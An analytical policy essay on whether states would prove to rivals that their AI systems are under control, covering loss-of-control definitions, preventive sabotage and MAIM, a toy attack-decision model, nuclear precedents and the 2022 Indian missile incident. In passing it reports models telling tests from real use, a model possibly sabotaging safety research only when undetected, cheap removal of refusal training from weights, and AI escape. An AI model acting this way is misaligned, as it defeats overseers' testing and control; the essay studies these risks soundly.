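# Why States Would Show Rivals That Their AI Systems Are Under Control, and Whether Rivals Could Believe Them

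## What a state would be trying to show, and to whom

A government with advanced AI developers on its territory knows, or thinks it knows, two things that other governments do not: what the AI systems can do, and whether they do what the people in charge of them want and stop on command. It usually gains by hiding what the systems can do. It may gain by showing that they are under control, because a foreign government that believes an AI project is out of control might sabotage or attack it. Below, the demonstrating state is the one trying to show control, and the rival is the one whose beliefs it wants to change. The United States and China could each play both roles.

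States sometimes reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that signalling such a capability can win a state political advantage but makes the capability less useful in war. They find that states signal more readily when the capability can be duplicated and when the adversary would struggle to counter it. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, treats American bombers and stealth aircraft, including the B-2 and the F-117, as cases of deliberate revelation.

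This trade-off is different for control. An air force that shows off a stealth bomber gives its opponent something to build defences against, whereas the bare fact that an AI system obeys its operators is of little use to anyone who wants to defeat it. But proving that the system obeys can reveal its capabilities, because it is hard to explain how well a safeguard catches misbehaviour without disclosing what the system attempted.

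### Controllability and loss of control

Controllability is the degree to which the people responsible for an AI system can direct, limit, correct and stop it. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, gives two conditions for it. The system must present its state to a controller clearly enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A driving-school car meets both, because the instructor can see the road and the speedometer and has a second brake pedal. Either condition can fail while the other holds. For example, if the windscreen were blacked out, the instructor would have no real control even though the brakes still worked.

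A state that claims its AI systems are under control may be claiming that other AI systems reliably oversee them. Developers increasingly use AI systems in this way, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

Loss of control here means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot promptly stop it. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to delete old messages from an inbox, but it starts deleting current ones and continues after its owner types "stop". The owner has lost control for those few minutes, even though the damage is small and a backup may repair it.

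Many experts set the bar a good deal higher. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 of them reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The fuller wording that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes over from them is that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, went through the competing definitions for the research organisation Apollo Research and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. They propose a scale that combines the severity of an event with the difficulty of ending it:

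- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain. The inbox belongs here.
- *Bounded loss of control*: great damage, which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control*: maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Two governments could talk past each other over this. A minister who has the strict sense in mind can truthfully announce that the country has never lost control of an AI system, while the listener across the table is worried about bounded events that cross a border. The confusion also runs the other way, since an honest report of a deviation may sound like a confession of catastrophe. The broad definition suits the problem better, I think most analysts of preventive war would agree,

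 because a rival that waits for the irrecoverable kind has waited too long. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, analysts expect loss of control to emerge gradually and treat early detection as essential to stability between states.

The demonstrating state may not itself know whether its AI systems are under control. Experts still have a poor understanding of how AI models work internally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how risky a system will be in use. This is partly because models have become better at telling tests from real use. Casper and Mindermann, who helped lead the writing of the Singapore agenda, count behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge to safety testing.

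There has been some progress in making tests more lifelike. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test in real use, in simulated use and in traditional handmade tests. On all three measures, the simulated rates came within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, while the traditional tests gave much higher rates. Even with more lifelike tests, a government would still be estimating how well it controls its own systems and would not know for certain.

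### Three messages and the fears they answer

A state can say "Our system is under control" to address a rival's fear of an accident, in which a system that nobody directs does damage in the rival's territory or networks. It can say "We will not use it against you" to address the fear that it will dominate the rival with AI that works exactly as intended. It can say "Our system is not that capable" to address the more basic fear that it has, or will soon have, AI powerful enough to worry about.

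In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the promise not to use AI against others. They imagine that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states, and ask how it could convince adversaries beforehand that it would not threaten their survival. They point out that an adversary may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would want to use it to threaten the adversary's survival. The first two doubts are about capability and the last is about intention. A rival could be reassured on all three points and still fear an accident, because whether American systems would do what the American government asks of them is a separate question.

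A promise of restraint does depend on control, though, because a government that cannot direct its AI systems cannot promise much about what they will do. But how an obedient system is used depends on the intentions of whoever commands it, so proof of control does not by itself calm a rival that fears domination, and may alarm it further.

The two messages can even conflict in how a system is engineered, because the firmest possible promise of restraint might weaken the claim to be in control. Patell and Guest discuss "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to crush an adversary. One version is an AI system that refuses to help with such an attack even when its operator requests it, so in that respect its own government would have less control over it. The guarantee would also have to survive as AI systems help build their successors,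 so developers would probably have to suppress the ability to modify a system's goals. Many researchers regard that ability as a precondition for reducing accidents.

The United States would find it hard to play down its AI capabilities, because several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Elaborate safeguards would not help, since they suggest that the systems are capable enough to need them.

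### Preventive action and reassurance

Preventive action is sabotage, attack or coercion that aims to stop another state's AI project before it becomes dangerous. States would be acting on a forecast, so a mistaken belief could trigger it as easily as a true one. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive strategic advantage will be technically possible, but they argue that adversaries who expect a rival to gain one might risk even nuclear escalation to protect their sovereignty. Researchers differ widely on how likely preventive action is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect states to deter one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage, at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

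That argument concerns domination, but a rival could also want to stop a project because it fears the owner will lose control of it, even if the owner means the rival no harm. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says there is relatively broad international agreement that loss of control is an outcome to avoid. A state may still be tempted to get ahead by interrupting its AI systems less often or using less computing power to supervise them, and each side can suspect the other of doing so.

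A state may try to get a rival to leave its AI project alone either through reassurance, which tries to lower the rival's fear, or through deterrence, which tries to raise it. But a threat of retaliation does little to persuade a government that expects a runaway system to ruin it anyway.

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether rivals can reassure each other at all. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about one another's intentions. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, uses a formal model to show that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals, which are acts that would be more burdensome for a state with something to hide. This works only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. The laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly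 support the direction of the effects Kydd predicts, but it is unclear how far the results apply to governments with armies.

The problem AI poses also differs from Kydd's, in which each state knows its own intentions but is uncertain about the other's. A government can sincerely believe that its AI systems are under control and be wrong. Its rival therefore has to judge its competence as well as its honesty, and a signal that proves good faith may leave the rival just as worried about the systems.

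### Governments, developers and rivals

Private companies build most frontier AI systems. In the United States, Patell and Guest observe, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI. A government that wants to show a rival that its country's AI is under control may therefore first have to get the evidence from these companies. They hold most of it, such as test results and records of incidents, and they have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, but risk management remained largely voluntary.

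Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warn in a brief on signalling in AI that the firm's interests may also differ from the government's. Companies may weigh the drawbacks of a public commitment differently from officials, and they can send signals without intending to. For example, a product launch that impresses investors could undo months of quiet diplomacy.

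Rivals may not distinguish between a state and its private AI companies. Patell and Guest cite the reception of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that achieved superhuman play at the board game Go. According to Xiao, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of private firms "as an extension of state capabilities". This view has some basis, since the US government has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of 200 million dollars, for military uses of AI, and its ties with the industry may grow closer. Even where the view is false, rivals who hold it will treat a company's accident as the state's and may hear a company's denial as an official line. CSET's researchers also see an opportunity, since compatible messages from public and private leaders can make a commitment more credible.

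A rival state also contains more than one audience. The Singapore agenda has contributors from Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, all in a personal capacity. Scientists on both sides evidently share a vocabulary for loss of control. But the officials who would recommend sabotage are probably different people, and they may never read the evidence that persuades the scientists.

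### Why a rival may be unable to check

A claim of control can be impossible to check in three senses, and opening the laboratory doors cures only one of them.

The rival may have no access to the system, or may not even know that it exists. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret systems could require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country.

Even with access to an AI system, a rival may find that no test settles whether the system is under control. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), evaluators tested a preview version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 for sabotage of safety research. They could not rule out that a model would sabotage research only when it was highly confident of going undetected.

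The system can also change after the check. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. The demonstrating state would therefore also have to prove that nobody has altered the model since the inspectors left.

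## When belief in control makes an attack less likely

If evidence makes a rival more confident that the demonstrating state controls its AI, the effect on the likelihood of an attack depends on whether the rival mostly feared an accident or domination.

### The argument that rivals will sabotage either way

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known forecast of preventive action, treats each of these fears as reason enough to attack and disable a rival's AI project. It imagines a state racing to build superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the state loses control of the system, it endangers every other country. If it keeps control, it could use the system to dominate the others, perhaps by locating their nuclear submarines and mobile launchers and so undoing their nuclear deterrents.

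They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other would retaliate. They think the AI version already exists, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage. They also think a government that expects sabotage will hesitate to make a bid for dominance.

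They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. In their illustration, developers build one AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace and run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. They think people would probably lose control of a recursion that ran at full speed under today's safeguards, but they also see it as the most likely route to a lead that nobody could close. A foreign intelligence agency that discovered a recursion would have reason to fear both outcomes and little idea which one would happen.

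They also expect governments to take greater risks than the builders of the atomic bomb did. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's senior physicists, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. Officials in an AI race might accept a more than ten per cent chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, with espionage at the bottom. The next rung is covert sabotage, in which hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants are higher up, followed by missile strikes and finally attacks or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself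 by moving its data centres underground, since construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

They think the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to let foreign inspectors in. A state that did so could protect its ordinary data centres from sabotage, because a rival could tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed aircraft flew over other countries' territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. But these inspections would mostly show that no dangerous project exists, and it is harder to show that an existing one is under control.

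Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect much the same reaction from rivals, although their aim is to persuade the United States not to race at all. An adversary might decide that it could keep a limited strike from escalating, and that even some risk of nuclear war was better than permanent insecurity. They allow that an adversary might not react this way if it did not grasp what superintelligence means, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself.

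### Would rivals act?

Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument, and several doubt that a lead in AI would threaten a nuclear power's survival. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on where the danger lies. James Fearon argues there that a nuclear state can answer any sufficiently serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. In his view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, would therefore give its owner only limited leverage over the United States or China. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a disarming first strike could be enough to cause an attack.

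Mueller nevertheless thinks that China's leaders may have no interest in attacking. They might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use, so sabotage would deprive them of something they want. They might also hold back because they doubt that Washington could control and wield AGI built by an American laboratory, though on Hendrycks and colleagues' argument the same doubt is a reason to strike.

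Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether any country will get far enough ahead to frighten the others. When they wrote, they put China only about six months behind the United States, and they thought Chinese spies could very likely steal an American model if they wanted to. Even if China were frightened, it might not dare to attack. The 2018 American nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. An attack would also break with habit, since governments regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

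Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because a saboteur only has to stop the project and does not need to survive a first strike or convince anyone of its identity. It does not need a precise red line either. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure, and nobody appears to want to test how devastating the attack would have to be.

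Analysts also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a saboteur could succeed with much less, since the largest data centres are hard to hide, security at most laboratories is lax and a few suppliers make the essential hardware. They disagree partly because they are considering different levels of escalation. Mazarr's objection is strong for a missile campaign but much weaker for a hacker with access to a training run.

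Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would give one side the chance to dominate the other. He expects more local dangers along the way, including AI systems that cause harm on their own. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that each invest in withstanding accidents and misuse. In that world a rival would still want to know whether foreign systems were under control, but it would have less reason to bomb them.

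### Acting without a clear view

A rival that is willing and able to attack still has to decide when. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that outsiders will struggle to judge how close a project is to superintelligence. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than the leading American ones. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and agencies have to watch a dozen or more laboratories at once. Spying meant to reassure both sides can also look like an attempt to steal the technology.

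These difficulties produce errors in both directions. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence and order an attack on a harmless project. Or they might miss a new model architecture and do nothing until it was too late. Arnold worries that each side, knowing the other faces the same choice, will strike early because it expects the other to.

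Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they say any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without their proposal. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are less optimistic. They think threats of sabotage keep the peace only where states can both see and damage one another's projects. This requires an awkward level of security, tight enough to keep out terrorists but loose enough to let in foreign intelligence services.

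All of this concerns how capable a system is. Outsiders have even more trouble checking whether a system can be controlled, so a rival's estimate of the chance of losing control is likely to rest on little evidence. That estimate may therefore be easy to raise or lower.

### How likely an attack is

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees about a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would set the American project back by at least six months. If attacks did cause such a delay, he sees about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a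 world war.

The product of these numbers is about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate of the probability that the threat of sabotage will slow AI development by six months or more. A state deciding whether to reassure its rival should look only at the first two numbers, because it would suffer the attack whether or not it later backed down. Their product is about 42 per cent. That figure is conditional on the United States racing to superintelligence, but Delaney notes that it might choose not to race, or not to race visibly, if it expected to be attacked.

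Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, are less worried. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The two estimates are closer than they look, because Delaney counts successful cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage as well as missile strikes. A government could easily think war unlikely and sabotage fairly likely.

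Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The country that is behind would then be in the most danger. Showing that its AI was under control might not protect it, because the leader would learn that its monopoly was about to end.

If attacks are as unlikely as RAND's researchers think, states have little incentive to demonstrate control, because they would be giving up secrets to prevent an attack that probably wouldn't happen anyway. The incentive is stronger if attacks include covert sabotage, which a rival could carry out with little effort or risk, or if even a small chance of war between nuclear powers is worth working hard to reduce.

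### The attack condition

Writing down what a rival has to weigh makes it easier to see when evidence of control would help. The model below is a construction for this text. None of the works discussed here contains it, and the numbers are illustrations, not estimates. It uses six quantities, all as the rival judges them:

- *p* is the probability that the demonstrating state loses control of its AI system.
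- *L* is what the rival would lose if that happened.
- *q* is the probability that the demonstrating state, if it keeps control, uses the system against the rival.
- *D* is what the rival would lose in that case.
- *s* is the probability that an attack would succeed in stopping the project.
- *C* is what the attack would cost the rival, including any retaliation.

If the rival does nothing, it loses *L* with probability *p*. With the remaining probability, 1 − *p*, the system stays under control, and the rival then loses *D* with probability *q*. Its expected loss from leaving the project alone is therefore

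*pL* + (1 − *p*)*qD*.

An attack removes this loss with probability *s* and costs *C* whether or not it works. The rival does better by attacking if

*s*[*pL* + (1 − *p*)*qD*] > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *s* gives a threshold, *C*/*s*. The rival attacks when its expected loss from doing nothing is above the threshold and holds back when it is below.

The threshold shows why low-cost sabotage is so hard to deter. A missile campaign that would cost the rival 36 units and had a 90 per cent chance of success would have a threshold of 40. A cyberattack that would cost 2 units would have the same threshold with only a 5 per cent chance of success. As Mueller points out, if an attack costs next to nothing, there is little reason not to try it even when it will probably fail.

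Demonstrating control lowers *p*, the probability of an accident, and raises by the same amount the probability that the system works as intended. The rival expects to lose *L* in an accident and *qD* if the system is controlled, so evidence of control reduces its expected loss only if *L* is greater than *qD*. If *L* is smaller, the same evidence makes the rival more afraid.

### Two rivals, one piece of evidence

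Suppose two rivals have the same threshold of 40. The demonstrating state publishes convincing evidence that its AI is under control, and both lower their estimate of *p* from 0.2 to 0.05.

| | Rival that mostly fears an accident | Rival that mostly fears domination |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if control fails (*L*) | 100 | 10 |
| Loss if the state uses the system against it (*D*) | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of such use (*q*) | 0.3 | 0.45 |
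| Expected loss before the evidence (*p* = 0.2) | 44 | 38 |
| Expected loss after the evidence (*p* = 0.05) | 33.5 | 43.25 |
| Result | Calls off the attack | Decides to attack |

For the rival that mostly fears an accident, the calculation before the evidence is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 44. Afterwards it is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 100 = 33.5, which is below the threshold. This rival could be a government that has tolerable relations with the demonstrating state and does not much expect to be bullied by it, but fears that a runaway system would spread beyond that state's borders. It had reluctantly decided to hack the project for everyone's good, and after seeing the evidence it can leave the project alone.

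The other rival expects a loss of control to do most of its damage in the country that built the system, where it might wreck networks and embarrass the government. But it thinks a controlled system is almost as likely as not to be used against it. Its expected harm therefore rises from 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.45 × 100 = 38 to 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.45 × 100 = 43.25 when it sees evidence of better control. Poor control had made the system less likely to be used against this rival, and doubts about Washington's control of its laboratories might reassure the Chinese leaders whom Mueller imagines in the same way. The evidence reduces that protection enough to make an attack worthwhile when it had not been before.

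A rival would hardly ever be in this position if the system is a true superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a technology that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be an existential threat if nobody controlled it. Delaney likewise thinks that a misaligned American superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would be no better for China than American dominance. If *L* is at least as large as *D*, it is greater than *qD* for any *q* below 1, so evidence of control always reassures the rival at least slightly.

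The alarming case is more plausible for systems that fall short of this. An AI system for offensive cyber operations might devastate a rival when used competently but only do damage in its owner's country when it malfunctions. A rival government might also expect any loss of control to be limited, or regard runaway AI as science fiction. The effect of safety evidence depends on how much harm the rival expects from a loss of control, so a complacent rival is harder to reassure than a worried one.

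Even when *L* is large, the effect can be too small to matter. Suppose that *L* and *D* are both 100 and *p* again falls from 0.2 to 0.05. If *q* is 0.3, the expected loss drops by 10.5 units. If *q* is 0.9, it drops by only 1.5. If the rival is certain that the demonstrating state will use the system against it, the expected loss does not change. This last case matches the strictest reading of the argument for MAIM, in which the rival's survival is at stake whether or not the system is under control. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this reading when they say that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use.

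They also mention that a state's allies would worry about the state losing control of superintelligence. An ally does not expect the system to be used against it, so its *q* is close to zero and nearly all of its fear is of an accident. Evidence of control would therefore reassure allies the most, but they are also the least likely to attack.

### Why control may need a promise of restraint

The rival that decided to attack in the second case could be dissuaded if the demonstrating state also lowered *q*. With *p* at 0.05, the expected loss is 0.5 + 95*q*, so a small reduction in *q*, from 0.45 to below about 0.42, would bring the loss under the threshold of 40. To return the expected loss to its level before the rival saw the evidence, *q* would have to fall to about 0.39.

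Making evidence of control reassuring in its own right would take much more. *L* is 10 here, so *qD* would have to be less than 10 and *q* less than 0.1. Hostile great powers probably can't get *q* that low. A more realistic aim is a promise strong enough to offset the alarm that the evidence causes.

There is also an argument for making the promise no later than the demonstration. A state that proves control first and promises restraint later leaves the rival above the threshold in the meantime. The promise is also slightly more effective when it accompanies the evidence, because a promise of restraint matters only if the state has control. Lowering *q* from 0.45 to 0.40 reduces the expected loss by 4 units when *p* is 0.2 and by 4.75 units when *p* is 0.05.

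Such promises are hard to make credible, a problem that Patell and Guest address. Delaney explains that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer face the international pressure that normally makes governments keep their word. He raises the possibility of a guarantee built into the AI itself, like those that Patell and Guest discuss, but doubts that the United States would constrain itself so much.

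The demonstrating state could instead try to raise the threshold. Mueller groups the ways of averting an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation, and reassuring or rewarding the would-be attacker. Stronger defences lower *s*, and threats of retaliation raise *C*. If either raised the threshold from 40 to 45, neither rival in the table would attack, before or after seeing the evidence. Protection has the advantage of working even if the rival's beliefs about control and intentions do not change.

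But fortification is expensive, and an attacker can target whatever the defender has left exposed. It can also undercut reassurance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that hardened its AI projects while refusing inspections would be confirming its hostile intentions. In the model, fortification raises the threshold but might also raise *q*, and a rival that saw the work under way would have a reason to attack before it was finished.

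The model treats each government as a single rational decision-maker and has the rival choose only once, though in reality the rival could wait, spy a little longer or start with the least escalatory action. It also assumes that a successful attack removes the whole danger, although sabotage might only delay it, and that evidence of control changes only *p*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a more elaborate model, which treats the race as a series of games, and finds that shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Still, the basic difficulty does not depend on these details. A rival that fears both the failure and the success of a system will be only partly reassured by evidence that the system is unlikely to fail.

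### What attacks on nuclear programmes show

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project out of fear that the rival would lose control of it. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, and Hendrycks and colleagues offer it as a model for covert sabotage of AI. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but did not do so.

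Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two countries had already fought each other, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two governments' foreign policies diverged. All three factors bear on whether a hostile government would use or exploit a bomb, and none measures how safely it ran its reactors.

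*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) focuses more on what the attacker can see. In its formal model, a state decides whether to build up its military power, and its opponent cannot fully observe the decision. The threat of preventive war would be enough to deter a build-up if the opponent could observe it fully. Without that information, the opponent may attack a state that is building nothing, which Debs and Monteiro illustrate with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Arnold fears the same false alarm over a stockpile of chips. This risk gives an innocent state a strong reason to allow inspections, although Iraq needed to prove that it had no weapons programme, not that it had a well-run one.

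Fear of an accident does not appear to have prompted any of the well-known attacks, though the danger of a radioactive release did affect the timing at Osirak. Israel attacked to stop Iraq from building a bomb, but it struck before the reactor was running because, its government explained, a later attack could have spread fallout over Baghdad. American planning about Pakistan's weapons was closer to a concern about control, but the concern was that people might seize them.

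In the nuclear cases, states therefore behaved like the rival that mostly fears domination. Better safety procedures at Osirak would not have saved it, and a more competent Iraqi programme would presumably have worried Israel more. But these cases cannot settle how states would react to AI that they thought was slipping out of control, and there is no history of attacks on AI projects to learn from. Wildeford and Delaney note that nuclear weapons are inert and very unlikely to launch themselves, whereas an advanced AI system might find a way to escape. A government afraid of a foreign bomb could concentrate on the people who would command it, but with AI it may have to worry about the system as well.

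## Why a state may prefer to seem less in control

If a government convinces its rivals that its AI systems always obey, it can no longer plausibly blame a malfunction when one of the systems breaks into a foreign ministry's network. It may also lose some bargaining power, because a state can sometimes frighten a rival into a concession by letting it think that events could get out of hand.

### What an accident excuses in law

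Calling something an accident helps a state less in law than in politics. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for conduct that the law attributes to it and breaches one of its obligations. The articles do not require intent as a general rule, although particular obligations may require it. Whatever soldiers and officials do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even when they disobey orders. A state can plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to comply. But the plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. A government that deployed an AI agent it knew to be unreliable would have trouble avoiding either exception.

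Intent matters more to whether the victim may lawfully respond with force. When the International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it considered whether the incidents that the United States blamed on Iran had been specifically aimed at American ships. Some lawyers infer that only an intentional act can be an armed attack that justifies force in self-defence, though others disagree. If the inference is right, a state that convinces others its attack was an accident may still owe compensation, but its victim has a much weaker case for using force in response.

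International law attributes an AI company's conduct to a state if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but not merely because the company is based there. Separately, a state must make reasonable efforts to stop people from using its territory to harm other states, a duty known as due diligence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged two British destroyers, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The court did not find that Albania had laid them.

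Whether a state made a reasonable effort depends partly on what it knew and what it was able to do. If a government has proved that it can stop its developers' systems at any moment, that proof becomes evidence against it when it fails to stop one. Claiming weakness is also risky, because a government that never supervised a dangerous industry may breach the duty through neglect.

In principle, a state could avoid some of this by showing that a company's engineers control the system while denying that the government controls the company. But rivals who regard private firms as an arm of the state would probably not accept the distinction. It is also unsettled how the rules apply to an AI agent that disobeys its operators.

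### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an unarmed Indian cruise missile came down about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan. It damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody. Pakistan's military announced the incursion the next day, and India took about two days to confirm it. The Indian Defence Ministry then blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and ordered an inquiry (Kimball 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*).

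India's acceptance that it had fired the missile by accident was an admission of poor control, and Pakistan treated it as one. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022), rejected India's "simplistic explanations" and asked what safeguards existed against accidental or unauthorised launches. It said an internal Indian inquiry was not enough because the missile had landed in Pakistan, and it demanded a joint one. According to ttef.in, the ministry also asked whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile.

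India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, repeated most of the earlier account to parliament on 15 March but left out the technical malfunction, as The Wire noticed. The Quint reported that he also called the missile system "highly reliable and safe", which was hard to reconcile with an accidental launch. Indian defence sources said that somebody would have had to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. A commentary in South Asia Times cited such details and India's slow response to argue that the launch might have been intentional.

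In August the Indian air force dismissed three officers after its inquiry found that their "deviation from the Standard Operating Procedures" had caused the launch, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The Tribune reported that the air force had already changed its missile-handling procedures in April. Blaming three people allowed India to admit a failure and still defend the design of the system. Dawn reported that Pakistan called the findings "unsatisfactory, deficient and inadequate" and again demanded a joint inquiry.

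More details became public because one of the officers went to court. The government told the Delhi High Court in 2023 that the accident had embarrassed India and could have led to war, The Wire reported. It said it had decided against a court martial partly because the evidence was sensitive, according to Pratidin Time's *Accidental BrahMos Firing Into Pakistan Cost India Rs 24 Cr*. In 2024 the air force explained that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. A joint inquiry might have established this two years earlier, but it would also have shown Pakistani officers how India stores and launches one of its main missiles.

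Pakistan did not fire back, though the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) mentions later reports that it had prepared a retaliatory strike. India's word probably did not decide the matter. Frank O'Donnell, interviewed by South Asian Voices, pointed out that there were no Indian troop movements or intercepted messages that would accompany an attack. The missile was also unarmed, and relations were fairly calm. Scientific American warned that Pakistan's military might have taken the same missile for a deliberate attack during a crisis.

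### Why good safeguards make accidents harder to believe

Invented numbers can illustrate the choice India faced. Suppose Pakistan thinks that in any given year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that India will deliberately fire a single unarmed missile at it, and a 1-in-100 chance that India will launch one by accident because it handles its missiles poorly. An accident is then ten times as likely as an attack, so if a missile arrives, the probability that India meant to fire it is about 9 per cent.

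Suppose India had already convinced Pakistan that its safeguards reduced the chance of an accident to 1 in 10,000. The same missile would then be ten times as likely to be deliberate as accidental, which puts the probability of intent at about 91 per cent. India could lower that probability only by persuading Pakistan that the safeguards were less reliable than it had claimed.

Still, a state with the better safeguards would have accidents a hundred times less often. A government that does not want to attack anyone should usually accept that trade. The excuse is most useful to a government that expects many accidents or plans to pass off deliberate acts as accidents. Rivals can work this out, so a state that conspicuously refuses to prove control may look as if it wants the excuse.

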